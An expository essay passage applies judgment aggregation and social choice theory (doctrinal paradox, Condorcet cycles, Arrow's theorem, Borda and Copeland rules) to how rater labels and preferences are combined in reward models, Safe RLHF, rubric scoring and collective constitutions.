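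A developer might prefer a rule that contradicts itself occasionally, but *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation* (2019) proves that a rule that respects "and" in most cases is close to an oligarchy, or to a rule that always gives the same answer. Earlier bounds of this kind depended on the number of voters, according to *Classification aggregation* (2026), but later ones do not.

These theorems are less discouraging for AI feedback than they sound, because "most cases" means most combinations of answers when all combinations are equally likely, as if the raters tossed coins. Real raters may approve of most responses. With two criteria, majority voting among such raters seldom gives contradictory results, as the earlier calculations showed, and it is nothing like an oligarchy.

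### Verdicts that need one criterion, or enough points

If a guide tells raters to remove a response when it is inaccurate or unsafe, it is the fever guide with yes and no swapped, so the same rule works. The group marks a response as inaccurate, unsafe or fit for removal if at least one rater does.

When the alternatives are merits, the same logic favours acceptance. Suppose a response passes if it cites a source or admits that it has none. The only rule of this kind that treats all raters alike accepts a criterion, or the verdict, as soon as one rater does, so a single lenient rater can pass everything. Requiring every rater to accept would lead to a contradiction if half of the raters saw only a citation and the other half saw only an admission. The group would pass the response unanimously but reject both criteria. The structure of the guide therefore determines whether the rule errs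 towards accepting or rejecting, whichever error the developer considers worse.

For most other verdicts, only dictatorships are possible. Nehring and Puppe show that when a single verdict depends on all of its criteria, an oligarchy with more than one member is possible only if exactly one combination of answers to the criteria makes the response pass, or exactly one makes it fail. A guide that requires two criteria out of three has four combinations that pass and four that fail. A guide that requires accuracy and either a citation or an admission has three that pass and five that fail. Under either guide, no consistent rule that settles every question separately can give more than one rater a say.

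Veto rules can also produce inconsistent results when there is a pass mark. Nehring and Puppe describe a department that scores job candidates for research and teaching and hires anyone with at least ten points in total. Suppose some members give a candidate 4 and 6, and the others give her 6 and 4. Everybody agrees that she has reached ten. But if each further point needs unanimous support, the group gives her 4 and 4, a total of only eight. Weighted rubrics with a pass mark have the same structure, so a developer who uses one cannot rely on a veto rule to keep the labels consistent.

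Two verdicts that each allow a veto rule on their own can also leave only a dictatorship when a guide combines them. Suppose a guide calls a reply helpful if and only if it is accurate and gives detailed instructions, and harmless if and only if it is polite and gives no detailed instructions. The veto rule for "helpful" must let any single rater deny that the reply gives detailed instructions, while the rule for "harmless" must let any single rater affirm it. These requirements conflict when raters disagree about the instructions, so only a dictatorship satisfies both verdicts. The same problem will affect any guide in which one feature counts in favour of one verdict and against another, as detail often does when developers want answers that are both useful and safe.

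### Guides that leave some discretion

So far the criteria have always determined the verdict. In *Justifiable Group Choice*, Nehring and Puppe (2009) study criteria that determine it only in some cases. In one of their examples, referees judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is original, and recommend for or against publication. Each referee must recommend against an incorrect paper and for one that is both correct and original, but may recommend either if the paper is correct but unoriginal.

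For this guide, the editor can use majority voting on correctness and on the recommendation, and require unanimity only for "original". Anyone who recommends the paper thinks it correct, so a majority for publication always comes with a majority for correctness. If the group calls the paper original, every referee thinks it is, so everyone who thinks it correct recommends it, and a majority for correctness is also a majority for publication. A developer could do the same with accuracy and style by requiring raters to pass responses that are accurate and well written, and letting them decide on accurate but clumsy ones. A single rater could then stop the group from calling a response well written, but could not veto its accuracy or the verdict.

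Nehring and Puppe also show when a group can decide the verdict by majority vote without giving anyone a veto on a criterion. Each criterion must always push the verdict in the same direction, and the guide must have either no combination of criteria that forces a pass or none that forces a fail. The weaker version of the fever guide meets both conditions. However, such a guide gives the developer less control over the verdicts, since two raters who agree on every criterion may still disagree about whether the response should pass.

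### Principles and the cases decided under them

Some developers ask people to judge general principles as well as outputs. Majority votes on the principles alone can produce an inconsistent set, even when any two of the principles are compatible. Suppose a panel of three votes on three rules for a chatbot: always answer in the user's language, always quote sources in the original, and never mix languages. When a source is in a foreign language, the chatbot can follow any two of these rules but not all three. If each panellist rejects a different rule, each rule still passes by two votes to one, so the panel adopts all three.

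If people judge both a principle and a case, the agenda contains a principle, a fact and a verdict. For example:

- Replies about a child's symptoms should say when to call a doctor.
- This reply is about a child's symptoms.
- This reply should say when to call a doctor.

Accepting the principle and the fact while rejecting the verdict is a contradiction. Because it involves three propositions, majority voting can produce it even when each person's judgments are consistent. Any other combination is reasonable. For example, someone can reject the general principle and still think that this particular reply should mention a doctor. This freedom makes the format easier to handle than a rubric that settles the verdict.

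With four raters, the developer can accept the principle if at least three of them do, the fact if at least three do, and the verdict if at least two do. If the principle and the fact both pass, at least two raters accepted both, so they also accepted the verdict, which needs only two votes. The accepted judgments never contradict each other, the rule treats all raters alike, and no single rater can overrule the other three. The same thresholds work for any number of cases under the principle, as long as each verdict depends on one principle and one fact.

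The meaning of "if" matters here. Logicians often count "if *p* then *q*" as true whenever *p* is false. On that reading, a rater who denies that the reply is about a child's symptoms accepts the principle as it applies to this reply. Dietrich and List show that this leaves only oligarchic rules, and the only one that treats raters alike adopts the principle as soon as a single rater accepts it. Few people would understand a written principle this way, but a developer who fills in missing answers by formal logic could introduce the problem without noticing.

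The number of raters matters too. Dietrich and List prove that any rule that settles each question separately must give some rater a veto if there are no more raters than propositions in the largest minimally inconsistent set. Three raters are therefore too few for a principle, a fact and a verdict. Suppose any two raters could outvote the third. If one rejected the principle and the verdict, another rejected the fact and the verdict, and the third accepted all three, the group would accept the principle and the fact but reject the verdict. If a case depends on a principle and two facts, the developer needs at least five raters to avoid a veto.

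## Pairwise comparisons read as judgments

A rater who makes a single pairwise comparison can't contradict themselves, as they could when applying a rubric or a list of principles. Once raters compare three or more responses to the same prompt, their judgments can be inconsistent. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C, so the comparisons constrain each other much as the answers on a labelling guide do.

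### Rankings as judgment sets

Comparing three responses to one prompt in pairs gives three yes-or-no questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? If raters cannot declare a tie, rejecting "A is better than B" means accepting "B is better than A", so each ranking corresponds to exactly one set of answers. A rater who ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst answers yes, yes and no.

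Three yes-or-no questions have eight possible sets of answers, but only six of them correspond to rankings. The other two, yes to everything and no to everything, are circular. They violate transitivity, the requirement that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Like the guide's rule in the fever example, transitivity makes some combinations of answers contradictory.

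Now suppose that three raters rank the responses in rotated orders.

| | A better than B? | B better than C? | C better than A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 (A, B, C) | yes | yes | no |
| Rater 2 (B, C, A) | no | yes | yes |
| Rater 3 (C, A, B) | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each proposition passes by two votes to one, and no ranking fits all three. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century, and List and Pettit showed in their 2004 paper how to write his paradox as a table of judgments. The paradox has the same structure as the employees' vote on the safety measure, where each person rejected one premise and was outnumbered on it. Majority voting can accept all three propositions because they form a minimally inconsistent set with more than two members.

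If three raters rank three responses at random, 12 of the 216 profiles produce a cycle, or about 5.6%. That is lower than the 9.4% for a guide with two criteria, but the risk grows with the number of responses. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a result that, even with three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 100% as responses are added. However, a cycle among the worst of fifty responses does little harm, and real raters don't rank at random.

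### Arrow's theorem as a special case

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends well beyond majority voting. His theorem covers rules that combine people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. Such a rule must be a dictatorship if it puts *x* above *y* whenever everybody does and if the group's order of *x* and *y* depends only on how people order those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives.

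Dietrich and List (2005), in *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, derived Arrow's theorem from a general theorem about judgments. They translate a ranking into a complete and consistent judgment set, and Arrow's independence condition into the independence condition of judgment aggregation. His unanimity condition becomes the requirement that the group accept any proposition that everybody accepts. The last step is to check that the agenda has the properties under which only dictatorships satisfy these conditions.

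One of them is path-connectedness. This chain of entailments leads from "A is better than B" to its opposite:

- "A is better than B", together with "B is better than C", entails "A is better than C".
- "A is better than C", together with "B is better than A", entails "B is better than C".
- "B is better than C", together with "C is better than A", entails "B is better than A".

A different proposition helps at each step, and none of them settles the conclusion by itself. So any group of raters that can get A ranked above B can also get B ranked above A. The other property, even-number negatability, holds because reversing the first two comparisons in the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" gives the ranking C, B, A. Both properties hold for any set of three or more responses, so the only rules left are dictatorships.

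Dietrich and List prove this for rankings without ties, whereas Arrow's original version allows them. List and Pettit's earlier theorem on ranking judgments requires anonymity, which is stronger than ruling out a dictator, and requires the rule to treat every pair of options alike. But it does not need the condition about unanimous agreement, so it applies even to rules that override a unanimous group. Porello (2010), in *Ranking judgments in Arrow's setting*, later proved List and Pettit's theorem from Arrow's.

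Nobody seems to have found a good way to translate judgments into pairwise comparisons. One could treat each complete answer sheet as an option and ask raters to rank the sheets, but a rater's own sheet shows only her favourite, not how she would rank the rest. List and Pettit, following Kornhauser, give an example of three judges whose majority answers contradict each other although one combination of answers beats every other in a head-to-head vote. In another example, the head-to-head votes form a cycle while the majority answers are consistent.

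If preferences are more like desires than beliefs, "A is better than B" may misrepresent a rater who simply likes A more. Dietrich and List suggest reading the proposition as "the group should rank A above B" and a rater's judgment set as the propositions she wants to be true. That seems adequate for AI feedback. Two raters with different tastes do not contradict each other, but the developer will train one system, and the raters can disagree about how it should rank the responses.

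### Fitting scores to a cycle

A reward model cannot rank responses in a cycle, because it gives each response a number. When the comparisons it is trained on contain a cycle, the model still ranks the responses, and the question is which ranking it produces.

The Bradley–Terry model says that response *x* beats response *y* with probability σ(r(*x*) − r(*y*)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. For each record that a response *w* beat a response *l*, the training software adds a loss of

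log(1 + exp(−(r(*w*) − r(*l*))))

and then adjusts the scores to make the total as small as possible. The loss is close to zero if the winner scores far above the loser, and large if the order is wrong.

To see which aggregation rule this amounts to, Halpern and colleagues consider an ideal case. The developer knows the share of raters P(*x* ≻ *y*) who prefer *x* to *y* for every pair, and the model can give each response any score at all. If every pair counts equally, the total loss over all ordered pairs is

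L(r) = −Σ P(*x* ≻ *y*) · log σ(r(*x*) − r(*y*))

At the minimum, a small change to any one score makes no difference to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to r(*x*) to zero gives

Σ σ(r(*x*) − r(*y*)) = Σ P(*x* ≻ *y*)

where both sums run over the responses *y* that *x* competes with. The left side is the number of contests the model expects *x* to win, and the right side is the number it wins on average in the data. So fitting makes these totals match for each response, but not the individual pairs.

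Let f(*t*) be the average chance that a response with score *t* beats one drawn at random from the whole set, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. Because f(*t*) strictly increases with *t*, ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate.

Ranking options by their average win rate is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda. According to Halpern and colleagues, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the matching condition in a 1929 paper on tournament results.

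In the rotated example, A beats B with two-thirds of the raters and loses to C with two-thirds, so its average win rate is 50%. The same holds for B and C, so all three responses get the same score. The fitted model predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show why no other scores would work. Scores predict a two-thirds share only if the winner is log 2, or about 0.69, above the loser. If A is 0.69 above B and B is 0.69 above C, then A is 1.39 above C. But C would have to be 0.69 above A to match the data.

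The tie also means training leaves the proportions of the three answers unchanged, because it changes the odds between two responses only if their scores differ. A model that originally gave A 70% of the time among A, B and C will still do so after training, however many raters the developer pays to repeat these comparisons.

The fitted scores also depend only on the vote totals for each question, as the majority labels did in the fever example. If two raters said yes to all three questions in the table and one said no to all three, each rater's preferences would be cyclic, but the reward model would be the same as for the three coherent raters.

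### When the scores overrule a majority

The scores and the majority can also differ when there is no cycle. Suppose five raters compare responses A, B and C. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A.

| | Average win rate | Fitted score | Majority contests won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1.24 | 2 |
| B | 70% | 1.55 | 1 |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0 |

Only differences between scores matter, so the table sets C's score to zero. Three of the five raters rank A first, so A wins a majority against both B and C. But B gets the highest score, because every rater prefers it to C, while two raters rank A last. The fitted model predicts that 42% of raters prefer A to B, but 60% do. If β, the strength with which training favours high scores, is 10, training multiplies the odds of B against A by about 21.

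This example violates all three majority requirements that Xiao and colleagues list. A response that most raters rank first should come first, as should a response that beats every other response head to head. If the majority's pairwise choices form a ranking, the fitted scores should reproduce it.

It also breaks independence. If the developer had never collected comparisons with C, the three-to-two vote would have put A above B. Adding C, a poor response, reverses that order even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. The fitted scores always form an order, they respect unanimous preferences in the ideal case, and no rater dictates them, so by Arrow's theorem they must violate independence for some set of preferences.

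The value of independence is debatable here too. Borda's rule uses the extra comparisons as a rough sign of how strongly raters feel, which a vote on A and B alone leaves out. It favours answers that nearly everybody finds acceptable, and Halpern and colleagues report the usual criticism that bland answers can beat distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Favouring widely acceptable answers may be right for a chatbot that answers medical questions from the general public, but it is less attractive for a tool that writes short stories.

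The scores' dependence on which responses are in the set is harder to defend. Suppose the rotated example also includes a paraphrase of A, which each rater ranks next to A, with an even split over which of the two is better. The win rates are now 56% for C, 50% for both versions of A and 44% for B. C now leads instead of tying with A and B, because it beats A and the set contains two versions of A. C also scores above B, although two of the three raters prefer B to C. Language models often produce near-duplicates, so the scores depend partly on which answers a model tends to repeat.

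Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that weights each response by how distinctive it is, so that several paraphrases together count about as much as a single answer. Adding a near-duplicate then changes the scores little. The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity between responses, and that choice affects the result.

### Taking the majority first

If the developer uses hard labels, a 60% share becomes 100% before she fits the scores. The derivation still holds, but a response's average win rate is now the share of head-to-head contests it wins by majority. Ranking responses by this share is the Copeland rule, which puts A first, then B, then C in the five-rater example.

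Choosing between soft and hard labels therefore also means choosing a voting rule. Xiao and colleagues prove that fitting to majority labels meets all three majority requirements and respects unanimous preferences if raters give complete rankings and the model can assign any scores. They recommend fitting to majority labels, which requires only a small change to the loss.

The Copeland rule does not restore independence. In the rotated example, each response wins one contest, so all three still get the same score. With the paraphrase of A, C wins two contests and B wins one, so C again ranks above B even though a majority prefers B. The rule also treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so in the five-rater example the two people who put A last do not affect A's score.

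If the majority's choices form a ranking, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between scores grow, so there is no finite best fit. In practice, developers have to stop training early or penalise large scores, and the size of the gaps then depends more on these settings than on the raters' choices.

### Does Arrow's theorem apply to reward models?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses Arrow's theorem to motivate her argument but says its formal conditions do not transfer directly to RLHF. The theorem is about rankings of separate options, whereas RLHF fits continuous scores to probabilities. She thinks the underlying lesson still applies, because no way of combining diverse preferences is neutral between values.

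Her caution is correct about trained reward models, but it goes too far if it means that the theorem never applies to fitted scores. If every rater ranks the same responses and the developer fits unrestricted scores, the procedure turns a profile of rankings into a ranking. Arrow studied this kind of rule, and computing scores as an intermediate step does not change that. Dietrich and List's translation covers only the order of a person's preferences, not their strength, so the theorem does not cover the extra information a developer would collect by asking raters how much better A is than B.

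Real pipelines also differ from the ideal case because raters see only a small sample of the possible comparisons and one function has to score every response to every prompt. In the ideal case, the fitted scores at least follow unanimous preferences, but Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved that the scores can violate them when each score has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the response.

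Suppose a reward model can use only the length of a response. A has 100 words, B has 200 and C has 1,100. Every rater ranks C first for its detail, and A above B because B is a padded version of A. The model can favour either long responses or short ones. The comparisons with C involve much bigger differences in length, so they have the most influence on the fit, and the model favours long responses. It therefore scores B above A, although every rater preferred A.

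Adding a feature for padding would solve this case, but the theorem guarantees that at least one problematic set of responses exists for each loss function in a broad family that includes the Bradley–Terry loss. Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure to richer reward models. According to Dong and colleagues, the same work found that reweighting the comparisons can restore both respect for unanimity and agreement with the majority's ranking. These proofs do not show how often trained reward models contradict unanimous raters.

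Xiao and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that RLHF works well in practice, despite violating so many requirements, because each pair of responses usually gets only one label. Every share P(*x* ≻ *y*) is then either 0 or 1, as if a majority label had already been taken. They prove that fitting unrestricted scores to such data reproduces the ranking in the labels if there is one, and ranks a response first if it wins all its comparisons.

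This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the "majority" on each pair is one person. Suppose the developer has the rotated raters and assigns each of the three pairs to one of them at random. A third of the time, the labels form a cycle and the reward model gives the three responses equal scores. The rest of the time, the labels form a ranking and the reward model reproduces it, but the ranking depends on who labeled which pair. If one rater ranks all the responses to a prompt, as OpenAI's raters did with four to nine responses at a time, there can be no cycle, but that rater is a dictator for that prompt.

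*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cautions that theorems about what a rule can guarantee on every possible input may be too pessimistic for realistic data, and may be too optimistic when the data change after deployment or people answer strategically. This caution applies here. The five-rater example needs no unusual preferences, but if nearly all raters agree, Borda and Copeland give the same order and the choice between them matters little.

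### More distinctions, more cycles

Dong and colleagues show that the size of the problem also depends on which responses the reward model can distinguish. The model usually converts a response into a list of numbers, called its representation, and computes a score from that list, so two responses with the same representation must get the same score. In the terms of judgment aggregation, the model has fewer propositions to order when responses share a representation.

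The model's excess loss, compared with a perfect prediction of the raters' choices, has two parts. The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as if they were the same. The agreement cost comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, such as cycles. A representation that makes finer distinctions reduces the embedding loss but can raise the agreement cost, because it exposes comparisons that had been hidden.

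In the rotated example, if the representation separates A, B and C, there is no embedding loss and the whole error is agreement cost. Suppose instead that the representation does not distinguish A from C. Two-thirds of the raters prefer A to B and one-third prefer C to B, so the combined response and B split the raters evenly. Equal scores fit that split exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. The total error is the same as before, because the model still predicts an even split on pairs that the raters split two to one, but all of it is now embedding loss.

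Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on synthetic data and on three sets of real preferences: ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi, and comparisons of chatbot answers. As the representations became more detailed, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They also prove that the common practice of training the representation and the score together is not guaranteed to find that point. So when a larger reward model fits its raters' comparisons less well than expected, noisy labels are not necessarily the cause.

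### Letting the answer be a probability

Arrow's theorem requires a definite ranking, but a chatbot can vary its answers. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that assign each response a probability without scoring it first. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that no other set would beat by a majority on average. In the rotated example, it gives each response a probability of one-third, and in the five-rater example it gives A a probability of one.

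The lottery in the rotated example follows from the raters' answers, unlike equal scores, which leave the original model's habits in place. Adding an exact copy of a response doesn't change the lottery, although adding a near-copy can. A user who asks the same question three times may get three different answers, which is fine for dinner suggestions but much less acceptable for the correct dose of a medicine.

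Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found that ordinary reward fitting can give every rater the same average satisfaction as a lottery that, for each comparison, picks one of its raters at random and follows her choice. The result applies to a model that chooses between two responses with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. It assumes that each rater's satisfaction with a response is a weighted sum of the response's features, and that the comparisons in training are of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as those in use.

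This follows from the matching condition that led to the Borda count. Fitting makes the model's predictions agree with the raters' choices on average for each feature, and average satisfaction depends only on those averages. In the rotated example, suppose rater 1 values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0. If the system follows a random rater, it chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, so she gains 1/6 over a coin toss. She gains another 1/6 on B against C but loses 1/3 on C against A, for a total of zero. The fitted model scores A, B and C equally and tosses a coin on every pair, so her total gain is also zero.

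If raters always pick the response they value more, this protocol is a case of voting by issues. Each comparison is a separate issue, the system's probability of choosing a response depends only on the votes on that issue, and an extra vote for a response never lowers that probability. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater cannot raise her own expected satisfaction by misreporting her preferences under any such rule. When each rater's share of the labels is the same on every comparison, the protocol is a random dictatorship, in which each person has a fixed chance of deciding.

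Independence is possible here because the protocol never has to give a yes-or-no answer. Probabilities of two-thirds for A over B, B over C and C over A do not contradict each other. But the fitted model is not an independent rule, because the probability it gives for one pair still depends on the other pairs. It matches the protocol only in the raters' average satisfaction.

The protection against tactical answers also applies only to the fitted model itself, and developers usually go on to train a system that strongly favours high scores. In the five-rater example, that system would mostly produce B. If the three raters who prefer A falsely ranked C above B, the win rates would be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B, and the system would mostly produce A. The raters would have changed the order of A and B by lying about C, which independence is meant to prevent.

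Equal treatment in the lottery also does not mean that everybody benefits. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot responses, and calculated how satisfied each would be under several methods. Under each of three methods (ordinary reward fitting, the random dictatorship and the method that maximised total satisfaction), some people did worse than if the system had chosen between the responses at random. These estimates rest on 15 features per response, and the researchers do not claim that 15 are enough in practice.

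## Voting on the reasons and deriving the verdict

A pairwise comparison records which response a rater chose but not why. If raters also judge each response on separate criteria, the developer can use the premise-based procedure. She takes a majority vote on whether the response meets each criterion (the premises), then derives the verdict (the conclusion) with a rule she fixed in advance, such as the guide's rule that a response is acceptable if and only if it is accurate and safe.

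In the fever example, two of the three raters call the response accurate and two call it safe. The developer therefore labels it accurate, safe and acceptable, although only rater 1 would have called it acceptable.

With an odd number of raters, and criteria that can hold in any combination, the procedure always gives complete and consistent labels. It accepts every profile and treats raters alike, so by List and Pettit's theorem it must violate systematicity. In the fever example, "accurate" and "unacceptable" each have two supporters, but only "accurate" passes. The verdict also violates independence. Suppose rater 3 had agreed with rater 2 that the response was accurate but unsafe. The raters' own verdicts would still be one acceptable and two unacceptable, but "safe" would lose by two votes to one, and the group's verdict would change from acceptable to unacceptable. The group's judgments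 on the criteria still satisfy independence.

Dietrich and List trace the main argument for the procedure to the view that a democratic group should base its decisions on reasons it has also settled collectively. If members vote only on outcomes, their reasons stay private. This argument has a practical version for developers, who can explain a label by pointing to the criterion that most raters found unmet. Another defence, that the procedure gets more verdicts right, holds only under certain conditions.

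### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

An early feedback method of this kind came from Peking University. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, started from the observation that helpfulness and harmlessness often conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a refusal is the safer response, but a complete and well-organised answer is the more helpful one. Raters who must choose an overall winner have to settle that conflict themselves. The researchers split the question up:

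1. A rater checks each response against 14 categories of harm and labels it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
2. The rater compares two responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. The developers fit a reward model to the helpfulness comparisons. They fit a second model, the cost model, to the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels, so that harmful responses tend to score above zero and safe ones below.
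4. They train the language model to earn a high average reward while keeping its average cost under a limit.

Paid crowdworkers supply the premises by judging helpfulness and safety, but no rater says which response is better overall. The training procedure derives a verdict from these judgments by maximising average reward minus λ times average cost. The weight λ rises while the model is too harmful and falls once it is within the limit.

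This rule is looser than "respond only if the response is safe" because it limits only the average cost. Dai and colleagues first applied the limit to every response but found that hard to enforce. If the limit is zero, a model that gives one response with a cost of 2 and three with a cost of −1 meets it, because the average is −0.25, even though a quarter of the responses are harmful. Developers can set a stricter limit, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet it. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), later methods replace the average with a limit that holds with high probability, or with a condition on the whole distribution of costs.

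Raters agreed more often when the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, against 61.7% on a single overall preference. These gains are modest, since two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. The difference was bigger in the researchers' own spot checks, where they approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall ones. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the labelling scheme, also found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and the safety label, so the two questions seem to measure different things.

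After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53% to 2.5%. Training on overall preferences also improved helpfulness, but it improved harmlessness much less. The language model was small even by the standards of 2023, and these results don't show that the raters would have endorsed the derived verdicts.

The raters may well have disagreed with some of the derived verdicts. Suppose, as a simplification, that a response should beat a refusal if and only if it is both more helpful and safe. One rater accepts both points, another finds the response more helpful but unsafe, and a third finds it safe but no more helpful. Each point has majority support, so the response wins, although two of the three raters would have chosen the refusal. The data don't show this conflict only because nobody asked the raters for an overall choice.

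### Rubric items marked one by one

Rubric scoring is the current form of this approach. *From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubrics as Rewards, a method that uses separate criteria for each task. A language model judges whether a response meets each criterion, and the developers combine the marks into a single score for training. The criteria serve as the premises, and the rule for combining the marks is typically a weighted sum.

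In one version that Qian and colleagues tested, the model that writes the rubric also rates the importance of each criterion from 1 to 5, and each criterion's weight is its rating divided by the sum of the ratings. For an answer about mixing two medicines, the model might give 5 to naming the interaction, 4 to the correct dose and 1 to recommending a pharmacist. A response that omits only the recommendation scores 0.9.

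Majorities can conflict when several models mark the same items, but not when one model marks every criterion. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) uses three models to check the quality of rubrics. The models judge each criterion on five properties, such as whether it measures a single behaviour, and the researchers take the majority judgement on each property before calculating an overall score.

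The rule for combining marks seems to matter less than the quality of the marks. Qian and colleagues kept the criteria and the marks fixed and compared four ways of combining the marks, which differed in their weights and in whether they combined related criteria first. With each of two judge models, all four methods picked the better of two responses between 71% and 73% of the time, and none beat the simplest by more than 0.3 percentage points. None of the methods failed a response for missing a single criterion, so the result does not cover rules that do, like the one in the fever guide.

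The marks were often wrong. The researchers edited good responses to break one known criterion each, then asked the two judges to mark every criterion separately. One judge identified exactly the broken criterion in only 27% of cases, and the other in 34%. The test is strict, since one wrong mark anywhere in the rubric counts as a failure, but an all-must-pass rule is just as strict.

Combining the marks also discards the reasons the procedure was supposed to provide. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 maths solutions written by a small language model. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, but a single score for the whole solution would reward them. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would be penalised. They linked each criterion to the step it concerned and rewarded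 the steps separately, which raised average accuracy on six maths benchmarks by 3.57 percentage points over Rubrics as Rewards.

### Public votes on principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name, in which people vote on the reasons before there are any cases to decide. According to *C3AI* (2025), the researchers collect guidelines for AI behaviour from the public through a voting system, use the votes to select some of them, group and rewrite these by hand as principles, and then train a model on the principles and evaluate it.

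The public supplies the general principles that serve as premises. The model applies these principles to each pair of responses and supplies the particular premises and the verdict. The votes do not determine how the model should weigh two principles that conflict in a particular case.

The researchers also have some influence on the premises. Four of them, Huang, Siddarth, Liane Lovitt and Deep Ganguli, turned the public's statements into principles, so the model does not always apply the text that people voted on. The final step is uncertain too. *C3AI* noted in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

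*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the principles that most participants choose govern the model in every case, even for users who rejected some or all of them. Majority voting on principles can also permit a reply that every participant finds unacceptable. Suppose three panellists vote on three principles: no diagnoses, no jokes about illness and no product recommendations. Each panellist accepts a different one and rejects the other two, so every principle loses by two votes to one. A reply that diagnoses a child's rash, jokes about it and recommends a cream breaks all three principles, so every panellist would find it unacceptable, but the panel has adopted no principle that rules it out.

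### Combining across values and across people

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish two tasks that developers often treat as one. Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on a decision, such as privacy and historical importance, while social aggregation combines different people's judgments.

They illustrate moral aggregation with a system that must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child, from a social media site. Removing it protects the child's dignity but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public-domain image available, but fails to protect the child's dignity. Removal therefore has one favourable point and leaving it up has two. If an option needs at least two favourable points to be permissible, the photograph stays.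 If a single unfavourable point rules an option out, neither option is permissible. The choice of rule can therefore change the outcome even when everyone agrees about the photograph.

Baum and Slavkovik argue that social aggregation cannot replace moral aggregation and only moves it elsewhere, where it is often hidden. For example, when developers ask raters for an overall preference, each rater weighs the values in her own head, and nobody records how. If developers instead take votes on separate criteria, they have to write down how much each criterion counts.

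The paper's distinction explains the doctrinal paradox well, although the paper does not discuss the paradox. The fever example contains six answers, which the developer has to combine in two directions.

| | Accurate? | Safe? | Combined across criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Combined across raters | yes | yes | ? |

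She gets "acceptable" in the last cell if she combines across people first and reads along its row, but "unacceptable" if she combines across values first and reads down its column. Averaging numerical scores in both directions would give the same result in either order, but majority votes and an all-must-pass rule do not.

In this example the order alone causes the conflict, because all three raters weigh the criteria the same way. When raters weigh them differently, the order also determines whose weights count. A developer who combines across people first imposes her own rule on everybody's assessments, while one who combines across values first lets each rater use her own. Baum and Slavkovik would say that either choice needs a moral justification. The question of order does not arise when only one person's values are used, and they think some decisions should not combine people's views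 at all. For example, they argue that if a phone's owner objects to nudity, her phone should follow her view and not the average of everyone's.

### Which propositions count as reasons

The procedure assumes that somebody has divided the agenda into premises and conclusions. *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and Mongin, 2010) allows any part of the agenda to serve as the premises, as long as it includes the negation of each of its members. Legal theory gives a reason to treat the existence of a contract and its breach as premises, but logic does not single them out. If the developer in the fever example treated "accurate", "safe" and "acceptable" as premises, the majority judgments on them would together imply that the guide's rule was false, although every rater accepts it.

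Even a developer who is sure that the verdict is the conclusion has to decide how finely to divide the reasons. Suppose three raters agree that a reply is accurate, and a reply is "safe" if it gives the right dose and says when to call a doctor. Rater 1 finds no fault, rater 2 objects to the dose, and rater 3 objects to the advice about the doctor. If "safe" is a premise, it loses two to one and the reply fails. If the dose and the advice are separate premises, each wins two to one and the reply passes.

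Safe RLHF asked raters to consider all 14 categories of harm before giving a single safety label. If three raters each saw a risk in a different category, all three would call the response unsafe, but a majority vote on each category would find no risk. The single label is more cautious, and it means that raters vote on a conclusion at the first stage and on premises only afterwards.

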